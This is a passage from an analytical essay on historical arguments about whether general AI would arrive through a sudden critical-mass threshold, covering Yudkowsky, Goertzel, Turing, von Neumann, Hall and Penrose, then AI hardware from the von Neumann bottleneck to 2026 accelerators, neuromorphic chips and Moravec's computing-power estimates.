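When each function improves from 90% to 99%, the version in which every function is indispensable goes from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. The curve is smooth and has no threshold, but the change would feel like a tipping point to someone who looks only at the finished machine. The curve is steepest near the top, where one extra percentage point in every function adds about ten points to the overall success rate.

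The engineer also has to improve all ten functions to get this effect. Perfecting one while the rest stay at 90% only raises the success rate from 35% to 39%. Adding a single function produces a jump when that function was missing and the others were already good. A machine with nine functions at 99% and no tenth never succeeds, but adding a tenth at 99% raises its success rate to 90%.

The independence assumption may understate the machine's overall success rate. If the functions tend to fail on the same hard tasks, the rate is higher than p¹⁰. At 80% per function, it could be anywhere between 11% and 80%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

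Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to biology. If separate genes produced the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene were present in 20% of a population, only 1 individual in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. He inferred that when a system has many interdependent parts, nearly every member of the species must have all of them. He therefore concluded that the differences that make one person slightly cleverer than another are superficial, and that AI researchers should try to reproduce the shared machinery that separates a human from an amoeba.

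This supports interdependence in finished organisms. Their evolutionary history gives less support to the tipping-point argument. Evolution has no foresight, so each part had to be useful when it first spread, before the later parts existed. Yudkowsky himself says that our ancestors evolved smarter and more complex systems without general intelligence, until enough had accumulated for evolution to reach it by accident. That last step might have been quite sudden, but the earlier parts were already useful before it.

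A part can also become indispensable later, after simpler systems have worked without it. Flatworms survive without a heart because they are thin enough for oxygen to diffuse in. Larger animals evolved with a heart and now die without one. Yudkowsky's comparison with the heart is therefore good evidence about what a finished body depends on, but not that simpler bodies were useless. Similarly, an AGI might collapse when somebody deletes its episodic memory, even if simpler systems were useful without it.

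Yudkowsky replied that human designers can plan ahead and add several components at once, so they don't need every intermediate version to be useful. This seems right, but it only means that designers could cross a gap if there is one.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel proposed cognitive synergy to explain why the parts of a mind would depend on each other. He held that a general intelligence with limited computing power needs several kinds of memory, for facts, procedures, episodes, attention and goals, each with its own way of producing new knowledge. In his account, each of these processes on its own runs into a combinatorial explosion, where the number of possibilities multiplies at every step, so the processes have to help each other past these explosions.

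A household robot that considers ten possible actions at each step has a million six-step plans to check. If its memory of past episodes narrows each step to two sensible options, it has only 64. With the same million checks, it could then look about 20 steps ahead.

Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to make this precise using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. He defined what it means for a process to be stuck, and defined synergy as a relationship in which processes help each other out when that happens. Leaving out most of the machinery, two processes A and B have synergy when A gets stuck on problems for which

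cost of translating the problem for B + cost of B's work + cost of translating the result back < cost of A carrying on alone.

Goertzel hoped that theorems linking synergy to general intelligence would follow. The definition is useful even without them because it includes the effort of translating knowledge between components. Two good components that store knowledge in incompatible forms may have no synergy, which fits his long-standing doubts about assembling a mind from other teams' parts.

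However, I don't think synergy of this kind gets us a tipping point by itself.

Without its episodic memory, the robot in the example plans only six steps ahead instead of 20. That is a serious loss, but six-step plans are still useful. On a two-step problem, the robot has to consider 100 plans instead of 4, which is a negligible difference for a computer.

Processes that can compensate for each other's failures are partial substitutes, which flattens the curve. Suppose that whenever one of the ten functions fails, the others compensate half the time. A function that works 80% of the time is then as good as one that works 90% of the time, and the whole machine's success rate rises from 11% to 35%. If nine functions were perfect and the tenth was missing, the machine would succeed half the time, whereas the strict version would always fail. Cassimatis designed his hybrids to work roughly like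 this.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) nevertheless drew the tipping-point conclusion in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, one of the fullest statements of it. They supposed that human-level AGI needs ten critical components. A system with eight, they suggested, would be dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly do anything. They presented this as a simplified illustration and acknowledged that no AGI theorist had produced such a list. They allowed that there might be many routes to AGI, including one with seven components, but expected each to follow roughly this pattern.

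Goertzel and Wigmore added a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", which is that for any given task, some simple narrow program will beat six of the ten components working without the other four. One reason is that a component built to cooperate needs extra flexibility to handle what the others send it. They had noticed this in OpenCog, the successor to Novamente, where fitting an AI process tightly to the others took more work than preparing a similar process for use on its own. This engineering observation is believable and would explain why half-built AGI systems kept losing to narrow AI. But a system can improve steadily while still losing to narrow programs, so the hypothesis doesn't require a jump at the end.

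They compared two-thirds of an AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which may not be much use. A commenter named Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, liked the idea. He pointed out that damage in many different places can impair working memory, because so many areas have to cooperate to support it. But he also described self-control and decision-making as divisible into many parts that injuries can affect separately. That looks like a mixture of the chain and the piano: the more complicated abilities are fragile, and a person who loses one often keeps others. (Brain injuries usually happen to people who developed with a whole brain, so they tell us only a little about half-built minds.)

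### Crude minds and intermediate stages

Yudkowsky's preferred order of construction makes premise 4 false. If a team starts with a crude version of every subsystem, it has no last function to add. It then improves all the parts together, which moves the machine along the smooth curve in the table.

Yudkowsky didn't expect the early part of that curve to look impressive. Someone on a mailing list asked what would come between useful preliminary projects, such as Cyc, and "boom! functioning, if very crude general intelligence". Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: rambling question on AI* that a crude general intelligence was itself an intermediate step, if "crude" meant that the modules communicated with each other but the whole system did nothing interesting. He added that anyone who wanted a useful application before then would have to build something less than a general intelligence.

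*Milestones for GISAI*, a post on the SL4 list, describes a finer sequence. At stage 5c+4b+3c, the system's thoughts become a little intelligent and adaptive. At 5c+4c+3c, it shows serious intelligence and occasional creativity. The programmers then fill in the rest of its general intelligence, and the AI rewrites itself from the programming language Flare into machine code. The two labels differ by only one letter, so the post evidently treats some steps as much more important than others, though it still includes several steps.

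Even Goertzel's circle expected AI to develop in stages. A chapter on Novamente in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* adapted the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of child development to AI and proposed four stages: infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. Each had its own achievements and its own way of controlling inference. An infantile system that learns to find hidden objects has made progress that can be checked, long before it can reason about its own reasoning. There could still be a jump between two stages, but the stages make it harder to argue that no progress would be visible until the end.

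### Ideas that prompt more ideas

Interdependence might make a machine start working suddenly, but it wouldn't keep the machine improving afterwards. The idea of continued improvement comes from critical mass in nuclear physics, which Turing had already used as an analogy in 1950.

Turing was answering Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do what people told it to. Turing agreed that someone might put an idea into a machine, get a response, and then see the machine go quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters the pile can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. This disturbance dies away if the pile is below the critical size but keeps growing if the pile is large enough.

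Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average "less than one idea in reply". He thought a small proportion were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals seemed very definitely subcritical to him. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

The arithmetic is short. If each idea prompts k more on average, one idea leads to k ideas in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. When k is below 1, the total, including the original idea, is

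1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

This gives 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is above 1, the sum has no limit. With k at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 ideas on average, although a particular chain can still die out early by chance.

Here a small change in k, such as from 0.99 to 1.01, does alter the kind of behaviour we get. Progress before the threshold should also look different from what we would expect under interdependence. As k approaches 1, the chains get longer, so a machine close to the threshold should already be noticeably productive. Its designers would see 2 ideas, then 10, then 100, whereas the designers in Goertzel and Wigmore's account would see very little until late on.

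But Turing didn't say what would raise k in a machine. In a pile it is size. In a mind it could be knowledge, memory, speed or the number of supporting functions, so using the comparison to defend a list of functions requires arguing that adding them raises k past 1. k may also change as the chain continues. If the easy ideas come first, k falls as they run out, and it can start above 1 and end below it. Turing called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

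John von Neumann described a different critical size in lectures in 1949. He had noticed an apparent conflict between machines and animals. A machine tool makes things simpler than itself, and a machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain a full description of it plus the rules for building it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet animals reproduce, and some of their descendants have become much more complicated.

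He proposed that both facts hold, at different levels of complication. Below some minimum number of parts, machines can only build simpler machines. Above it, they can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become explosive. Assuming one or two dozen types of simple part, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but he had no good estimate.

He also worked out how a machine could escape the apparent paradox:

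1. A constructor builds any machine from a written description of it.
2. A copier duplicates the description without having to interpret it.
3. A controller runs the constructor and then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine.

If the description covers the constructor, copier and controller, the machine reproduces itself. If the description also covers an extra device, the offspring has a device its parent lacked, so it is more complicated.

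This result about construction shows that a process can change qualitatively above a certain level of organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about minds, since more complicated offspring needn't be more intelligent. The arrangement of the parts matters as well as their number, because millions of parts in a heap reproduce nothing. Von Neumann recognised that the minimum number of parts depends on how we define them. On a modern computer, a program that copies itself can be a few lines long because the operating system does the rest. Lists of supporting functions have the same weakness. Whether a mind has seven functions or a hundred depends on how the designer divides it up, so it's hard to see how any particular number could be critical.

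### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

Another SL4 exchange, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, moved from building every function by hand to letting the machine build them. One participant predicted that engineers who coded an AI explicitly would fall short because general intelligence isn't a property of a simple system. The reply, "So we do a seed", proposed writing a small program that would build the rest of the AI itself.

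The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of this idea in the 1960s. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people, so it doesn't show whether a weaker machine, such as a seed, could reach that level on its own.

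J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, addressed this question twice. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) called a program that learns and extends itself the key watershed in AI, and thought all the other pieces were essentially in place. This is close to the simplest form of the critical-mass claim, since only one function is missing. That function is a big one, because a program that could learn and extend itself might supply many of the others.

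Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, was more careful. He started from what some researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. These researchers had watched decades of learning programs start promisingly and then stop improving. Hall asked whether there is a level of ability above which programs no longer stall. He called that level universality, by analogy with Turing's universal machines, though it is a separate idea and nobody has proved that such a level exists.

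Hall distinguished universality from human-level ability and from speed, which people confuse with it. Human-level ability isn't enough, because people might build an AI as clever as themselves, which could then build another just as clever, and so on forever without any improvement. Extrapolating from the growth of computing power, Hall expected the same human-level software to run 1,000 times faster after ten years and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but it would still be the same mind.

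Much of the case against universality came from experience. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement as a topic. Later systems either learned from experience but only within a predefined area, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. EURISKO and its predecessor AM came closest to what researchers wanted, but both stalled when, in Turing's terms, their k seems to have dropped below 1.

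There was also a theoretical objection, based on the inductive bias that every learner needs. This is a built-in preference for some conclusions over others, and learners need it because data alone never settle which pattern to expect next. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it general but impractically slow on all but small problems. If this trade-off is unavoidable, no learner can be both usable and universal.

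On the other side, Hall pointed to evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds. By the same reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he argued, there must be some way to keep a search manageable as the results get more complicated, and programmers might be able to copy it. He added that Solomonoff's method of prediction can be approximated better and better, so no known theorem limits learning machines to a fixed level.

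Hall also compared people with chimpanzees. There were about 100,000 chimpanzees in the world, roughly the number of people born every eight hours. Hall thought so large a difference between such close relatives needed a qualitative explanation, and proposed that people have a general, unlimited ability to learn. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing's arithmetic offers another explanation. If chimpanzees pass on and build upon slightly less than one new idea for each old one, and people slightly more than one, a modest difference in ability would produce a vast difference in results without any new kind of mental ability.

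Hall found an argument about science most compelling. An individual has limited memory, gets set in their ways and eventually dies, but the scientific community has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn, partly because its members have different biases and some of them turn out to be right. If we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them, and that community could keep improving.

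This partly answers the inductive-bias objection, since a group can try many biases at once. It is better evidence for self-sustaining learning than for self-improvement, because scientists have greatly improved their methods and instruments while their brains have stayed much the same. The number of scientists has also grown, so not all of the acceleration comes from ideas prompting new ideas.

Hall concluded that universality is possible, but that reaching it would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected any takeoff to be slower than people imagined, because early versions would be incomplete and full of bugs, and theories would take time to develop and more time to put into practice. He also predicted, in support of this view, that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming turned out to be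 one of the things AI learned to do well early on. His point about communities doesn't depend on that prediction. If a community is necessary, adding the last missing function to a single machine wouldn't be enough to set off runaway growth.

### Can anyone refute a threshold that nobody has measured?

In a mailing-list debate on 14 October 1996, Dan Clemmensen expected a researcher with enough computing tools to set off a rapid takeoff. Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: What is Intelligence?*, asked why this hadn't happened already. He pointed out that people had used computers for half a century, with plenty of feedback from better computers to better work, and growth had stayed relatively steady.

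Clemmensen answered that the internet had not yet reached critical mass. More machines were joining it, and the last missing piece might be more computing power, a visualisation package, decision-support software, or a database of knowledge. Then the internet might become supercritical, and a single seed could set off a phase change. Hanson replied that machines had been joining for a long time and that all these kinds of software already existed. He inferred that Clemmensen must have in mind some critical number of machines, or some special effect of programs nobody had seen yet, and both seemed to him like wishful thinking.

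Hanson had the stronger argument. The absence of a takeoff isn't much evidence against a threshold, since nothing dramatic should happen below one. But Clemmensen gave no number and offered several candidates for the missing piece, so he could explain any disappointing year by saying that the critical mass was a bit further off. The steady growth is some evidence against him, because a process approaching k = 1 should show longer chains of improvement before it gets there.

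Goertzel and Wigmore's version is open to the same charge. They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediate results, because weak results needn't mean that a design is on the wrong path. That may be true, but a bad design also produces weak results. Without a list of the required components, an outsider can't tell a system that is 80% complete from one that will never work. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this suspicion. They insisted that they weren't trying to avoid tests and said they would celebrate if anybody found a good measure of partial progress.

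Every proposed test looked decisive to some researchers and easy to game to others. One example was the coffee test, associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. Russell Wallace suggested on the AGI list that the problem was using single tests, and that a compound test of many tasks would work better. Goertzel answered that different weightings of the tasks would put different systems ahead. That is a fair objection to a precise ranking, but a system that improved on nearly all the tasks would come out ahead under most weightings.

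Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher with an interest in psychology, thought the problem went deeper. His chapter in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* drew on the study of complex systems, whose overall behaviour can be virtually impossible to derive from the rules their parts follow. A familiar example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. An off cell turns on when exactly three neighbours are on. If we change three to two, most small patterns spread across the grid instead of settling down, which would be hard to guess without running the game.

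Loosemore argued that intelligence probably involves some complexity of this kind. If so, nobody can start from the behaviour they want and deduce the right mechanisms. He proposed that AI researchers systematically test many variations and observe the overall behaviour of each. In the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, he described the danger as a lack of smoothness. Two systems may behave almost alike but have very different mechanisms, so a team that needs only a slightly better system may find that no small adjustment produces it. His remedy was to stay close to the human design, because he thought evolution had already found a range of designs where small changes have manageable effects.

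Goertzel agreed that there were difficulties both within the modules and between them, but thought careful analysis could still find a workable design, which the team would then tune. Loosemore was less confident. If he was right, that also weakens the simple critical-mass picture. A machine with all ten functions could still fail because of a detail inside one of them, and the number of functions already built would be a poor guide to how close it was to working.

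Researchers can test some of this without waiting for a complete mind. If the success rates of ten functions multiply, improving each from 50% to 60% raises overall success from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Both rates are low, but a team that ran several thousand trials could measure the sixfold difference. If one function is missing, the team can choose tasks that need only two or three of the others and compare each function alone with the combination. Novamente's researchers could have repeated the fetch experiment with the attention economy, with program evolution and with both, and checked whether the two produced larger gains together than separately.

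## Does the computer hardware itself have to change?

Goertzel, Yudkowsky and most of their circle looked for the missing ingredient in software. Some people on similar mailing lists thought no software would be enough, because the stored-program computer was the wrong machine. Some held that no digital program could think, however fast it ran. Others thought a suitable program might exist but would run too slowly on ordinary computers to be useful. A computer a thousand times faster might satisfy this second group.

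### Could any digital program think?

David Noziglia raised the objection of principle with Goertzel on the AGI list in 2002. He accepted that researchers could build programs for separate intelligent tasks and even coordinate them. But he wrote that the next step was impossible, and that "AGI" was the wrong name for it. In his view, they really wanted artificial consciousness, which nobody could construct from finite programs. He also suspected that "linear binary programs" could never give rise to an autonomous entity.

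Goertzel, who had once held a similar view, replied that digital programs generally represent nonlinear systems. (In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and a single conditional jump can break that rule.) He expected that an AGI, once built, would be conscious without further work. As a panpsychist, he thought everything is slightly conscious, down to particles. He also associated consciousness with chance, which seems to exclude deterministic programs, but he argued that chance depends on the observer. No really complex system can fully predict itself, he reasoned, so even a deterministic one would display chance, and therefore consciousness, from its own point of view.

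Goertzel didn't expect this to convince anyone, and it probably shouldn't, because a weather simulation is also too complicated to predict without running it, and few people think it is conscious. His more useful point was that engineers don't have to solve this puzzle before building an AGI. A machine could learn and solve many kinds of problems whether or not it experiences anything. Noziglia had already conceded that machines could do a good part of this.

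Colin Hales (2002) made a related objection in *Nightline comments on AI*. He compared a program to a cake recipe, which represents a cake to a trained cook but isn't a cake. He wanted machines that were cellular, parallel, and grown or trained instead of coded. He called Franklin's IDA a hand tool, useful for testing ideas about the brain but not a brain.

A simulated pocket calculator gives real answers because the product of a calculation is information, whereas nobody can eat a simulated cake. Planning a route round a box in the hallway looks more like the calculator than the cake. Experience might be more like the cake, and Hales cared a lot about experience, so his argument is stronger against artificial consciousness than against artificial intelligence. Training also turned out to work on digital hardware.

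### Penrose and the unprovable statement

Roger Penrose's argument is more precise and concerns mathematical ability. Penrose (1990) held that mental states depend on physical laws, and asked whether those laws and conscious thought are computable. He argued that thought isn't computable, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

1. Suppose a program F produces every mathematical statement that human mathematicians can establish.
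2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F never produces G.
3. If F never contradicts itself, it can't produce G, so G is true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. They can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

The main reply is that step 4 assumes mathematicians know F never contradicts itself. A program that captured all of human mathematical ability would be enormous, and people make mistakes, so mathematicians might have no way of knowing this. If they don't know it, they can establish only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can produce that conditional statement too. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the consistency objection first and also covers an earlier version of the argument by the philosopher J.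 R. Lucas.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found Penrose's second argument more interesting and novel. It is meant to work without inspecting F, but it still requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is sound, which is hard to grant for much the same reason.

If Penrose were right, a different digital chip wouldn't help, because his argument applies to anything that carries out a computable procedure, including a massively parallel computer, and not just to von Neumann's design. The argument also doesn't identify a theorem that no computer can prove, because a second program with one extra assumption can prove G. According to a review of *Shadows of the Mind* in the mathematics magazine Plus, Penrose treated mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms. That makes it easy to mistake a conclusion about one for a conclusion about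 the others.

### One addition, four trips to memory

In *Hawking on AI dominance*, Eugene Leitl (2001) complained that ordinary computers are inefficient. He described them as "CPU smart, memory dumb", where the CPU is the processor, and pointed out that they usually work in sequence, while the brain is massively parallel.

Turing's sample instruction takes four trips to memory for one addition: one to fetch the instruction, two to read the numbers, and one to write back the result. Instructions and data share the connection between memory and processor, and the processor often has to wait for them, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

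It still limits AI today. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in all. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list an Nvidia chip, the B200, that can hold this model. It reads 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory and does about 2,250 trillion arithmetic operations a second. To produce one token for one user, it has to read all the parameters and do a multiplication and an addition with each:

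reading time = 140 / 8,000 seconds = 17.5 milliseconds

arithmetic time = (2 × 70 billion) / 2,250 trillion seconds = 0.06 milliseconds

At these rates, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users at once can reduce this waste, because the chip then uses each parameter several times per reading. But each user's conversation has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip has to reread for every token. Patel and Singh put this store at 43 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model and a text of 128,000 tokens. They also estimate that fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes hundreds of times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it.

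A single processor can nevertheless simulate a parallel machine exactly. It keeps two copies of the machine's state, works out each unit's next state from the old copy, and writes it into the new one. After updating every unit, it swaps the copies. If each unit takes one step to update, the processor needs a million steps to simulate what a parallel machine with a million units does in one. The answer is the same, but it might come too late for a robot to use.

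Parallel hardware also has limited benefit when the possibilities multiply as the household robot plans further ahead. If the robot has ten possible actions at each step, a million processors let it look only six steps further ahead than one processor could in the same time.

### De Garis's artificial brains

Hugo de Garis evolved small neural networks that made a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy walk, turn, peck at food and mate. His Macintosh simulated the networks serially, so each one he added slowed Lizzy down. In *CAM-Brain*, de Garis (1996) therefore planned to use special hardware at the Japanese research institute ATR, and aimed to have an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

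He wanted to assemble this brain from thousands of small networks, or modules, each evolved for one simple task. The procedure for a module went roughly like this:

1. Start with 100 random strings of instructions for growing a network.
2. Grow each network and measure how well it does the task.
3. Mutate and recombine the strings that produced the best networks.
4. Repeat for 100 generations and keep the best network.

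Producing one module takes 10,000 tests. The networks grew on a grid of cells that, as in the Game of Life, change according to their neighbours, and de Garis allowed a million cells and 500 updates for each test. The best machine then available, which he described as essentially serial, updated 200 million cells a second and would take about seven hours per module. He hoped that a massively parallel machine under development would update 100 billion cells a second and finish a module in about a minute. 10,000 modules would take about eight years on the first machine and six days on the second, so de Garis had a good practical reason to want other hardware.

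De Garis never got the billion neurons. A later version of the project was designed for at most 75 million and used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *Building a cheaper artificial brain*, De Garis, Ce and Batty (2005) then cut the cost from $500,000 to about $3,000 by using one commercial FPGA board.

His paper for the 2006 workshop, printed in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, showed how such a board could speed up the evolution of individual modules. He later said it did this about 50 times faster than an ordinary PC. He hoped the speedup would make brains of tens of thousands of modules practical, but the paper didn't demonstrate one.

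De Garis needed the special chip only to evolve the modules. In *Artificial Brains* (de Garis, 2008), the assembled brain runs on an ordinary PC, which updates every neuron 25 times a second. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues at Xiamen University in China, reports a test of this using dummy modules of about 1,000 connections each. A PC could update tens of thousands of them one after another at that rate, which was fast enough for the brain de Garis had in mind. For 10,000 modules, this means processing 250 million connections a second.

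By October 2008 the team had evolved detectors for faces, shoes and mobile phones. The shoe detector rejected about 95% of faces. The team had not yet built its first "micro-brain", which would have a dozen or so modules. Human "brain architects" would have to decide how to connect them, and faster chips didn't help with that. By 2011 the team was evolving modules in seconds on an Nvidia "Tesla" computer, but the chapter *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still described the complete brain in the future tense.

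### The chips that run AI in 2026

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed to draw images. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, chips that speed up the arithmetic in neural networks. Google has trained its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on a cluster of roughly 500,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer.

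All of these chips still run programs. A GPU goes through the same cycle as Turing's machine, but it applies each instruction to many pieces of data at once. A TPU passes numbers through a grid of multipliers, so fewer intermediate results go back to memory. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the same wafer as 900,000 small processors. Some accelerators keep instructions apart from data, unlike the 1945 design, but engineers can still change what the chip does by loading a different program. The program for running a language model is short and repetitive. Most of the model's ability is in its parameters, which the chip handles as data.

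Accelerators differ in flexibility, and software support matters as much as the circuits. An AMD chip had better specifications than Nvidia's H100 but was slower in independent tests. Patel and Singh attribute the gap to AMD's less mature software. This helps explain why radically different hardware has trouble catching on even when its specifications look better.

Leitl was right that efficient AI would need massive parallelism, but he thought that clusters of ordinary machines were good only for prototypes and that the von Neumann design would have to be replaced. Companies got most of the parallelism they needed by connecting large numbers of programmable chips. They have reduced the bottleneck in moving data between memory and processor, but haven't eliminated it. Nvidia's H200, for example, does arithmetic no faster than the H100 before it, but reads from memory about 43% faster.

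### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips go further by copying some features of the brain. They keep memory next to the circuits that compute, and many do work only when a signal, or "spike", arrives, so idle units use very little energy.

Their designers often point out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one large AI chip uses hundreds. *More than MACs* (2025) objects that this ignores how much work each does. A person who speaks 150 words a minute on 20 watts uses 8 joules per word. Patel and Singh give a figure of 1 to 3 joules per token for a 70-billion-parameter model on chips made by the company Groq. The brain's advantage is therefore much less obvious per word than per second, though the comparison is rough because the brain also handles vision, movement and vital functions, and a person may put more thought into each word.

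For language models, the most relevant results come from Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) adapted a complete model with 370 million parameters to the chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes similar work in which each connection strength is −1, 0 or 1, so the chip can add, skip or subtract instead of multiplying. It cites up to 10 times less energy than edge GPUs, which are smaller GPUs for devices outside data centres, and 4 times their throughput.

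Further gains may come from keeping more of the network inactive. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates that this would make a 370-million-parameter model 3.5 times faster at reading a prompt and 5.4 times faster at generating text, and reduce energy use by the same factors. The researchers calculated these figures from earlier measurements on 24 Loihi chips. The model is also tiny by current standards. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has more than 400 times as many parameters.

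Other brain-inspired devices have achieved larger gains on narrower tasks. A chip from Peking University, which stores and processes data in the same memory array, modelled brain structures up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100, according to Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026). The A100 dates from 2020, and the figure is for that one task. Another chip classified emotions from recordings of the brain's electrical activity in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard neural networks, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026). Researchers at Cambridge have made a component, not yet a computer, that both stores and processes information. It could cut AI energy use by 70%, according to IO+'s *New brain-like chip could slash AI energy use by 70%* (2026).

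Patel and Singh judged in August 2026 that neuromorphic hardware was promising but not ready to run the largest models. If it becomes ready, it could make AI much cheaper, but an ordinary computer could do every computation in these results, only more slowly. Loihi 2 still relies partly on stored programs, since engineers write small programs that define how its artificial neurons change state and when they fire.

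## Was the main shortage good design or computing power?

Much of the argument about kinds of hardware is about the quantity of computing power. Some researchers thought AI had disappointed because its computers were thousands or millions of times too slow. Others thought the computers were fast enough, or nearly, and that nobody knew what to run on them. But when they gave numbers, most researchers in both camps turned out to want some combination of more computing power and better design.

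### A million times too slow

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, a researcher at Stanford, was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), he estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at tasks that come naturally, such as seeing. He thought many early AI researchers had suspected this but that the field had since stopped mentioning it, partly for fear of making AI look impractical and losing funding.

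He reached his estimate in two ways, both times starting from the PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research.

The first calculation was about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated what the eye sees as an image of a million points. A thin layer of neurons can apply one simple operation to the whole image, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, and the eye handles about ten images a second:

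1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10,000 whole-image operations a second.

A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered this estimate to about 100,000 times because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

The second calculation measured, in bits per second, how many different states a machine could move into. Moravec assumed a brain of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing 1,000 times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 carried out a million instructions a second, each one of about 2²⁷ possible instructions, which gives at most 27 million bits a second. By this measure, the brain's capacity is about 1.5 million times the PDP-10's.

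The agreement between the two results is less significant than it looks, because the second calculation measures variety, which can be useless. By this measure, 40 billion coins flipped 1,000 times a second would equal the brain. Moravec also pointed out that the components of such a computer could reach a trillion bits a second if engineers rewired them for each new task. That would reduce the gap to a factor of only 40, so most of the shortfall came from making the machine general-purpose and easy to program.

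His experience with the vehicle is a better argument. His program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. Some ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, and he couldn't reasonably try those. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet. He was almost certain this would help, and it needed very little extra programming. A shortage of computing power can therefore look like a shortage of good ideas, because researchers never find out which of their ideas are good.

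Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. He wrote that even a shingle will fly with enough power, and that engineers refine wings most effectively once they have bad aeroplanes to learn from. Intelligence had also evolved more than once, in octopuses as well as in birds and mammals, which suggested to him that it was easier to build than people assumed.

He predicted that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for human equivalence in 1987. A small computer, somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them, and he thought human equivalence needed a million. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, but he expected the microprocessor boom to cut them a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. At the old rate, it would have taken until 1992. No machine had human abilities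 by either date.

### What a thousandfold disagreement is worth in years

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known later estimate, that a machine equivalent to a human brain would need 10,000 trillion operations a second. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall compared this with other estimates, including a later one by Moravec, that were 100 to 1,000 times lower, or between 10 trillion and 100 trillion.

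According to Hall, the low estimates apply if programmers work out what each part of the brain does and find their own shortcuts for doing it, whereas Kurzweil's applies if the machine has to simulate the brain in more detail. The gap between them, a factor of 100 to 1,000, is therefore a rough estimate of how much computing power a good design saves.

To turn it into years, suppose the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every T years. A requirement R times larger then becomes affordable later by

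delay = T × log₂(R).

The base-2 logarithm is about 6.6 for a factor of 100 and about 10 for a factor of 1,000. Hall expected $1,000 to buy 1 trillion operations a second in 2010 and 1,000 trillion in 2020, which means computing power per dollar would double every year. The table starts from his 2010 figure and adds a slower doubling time for comparison.

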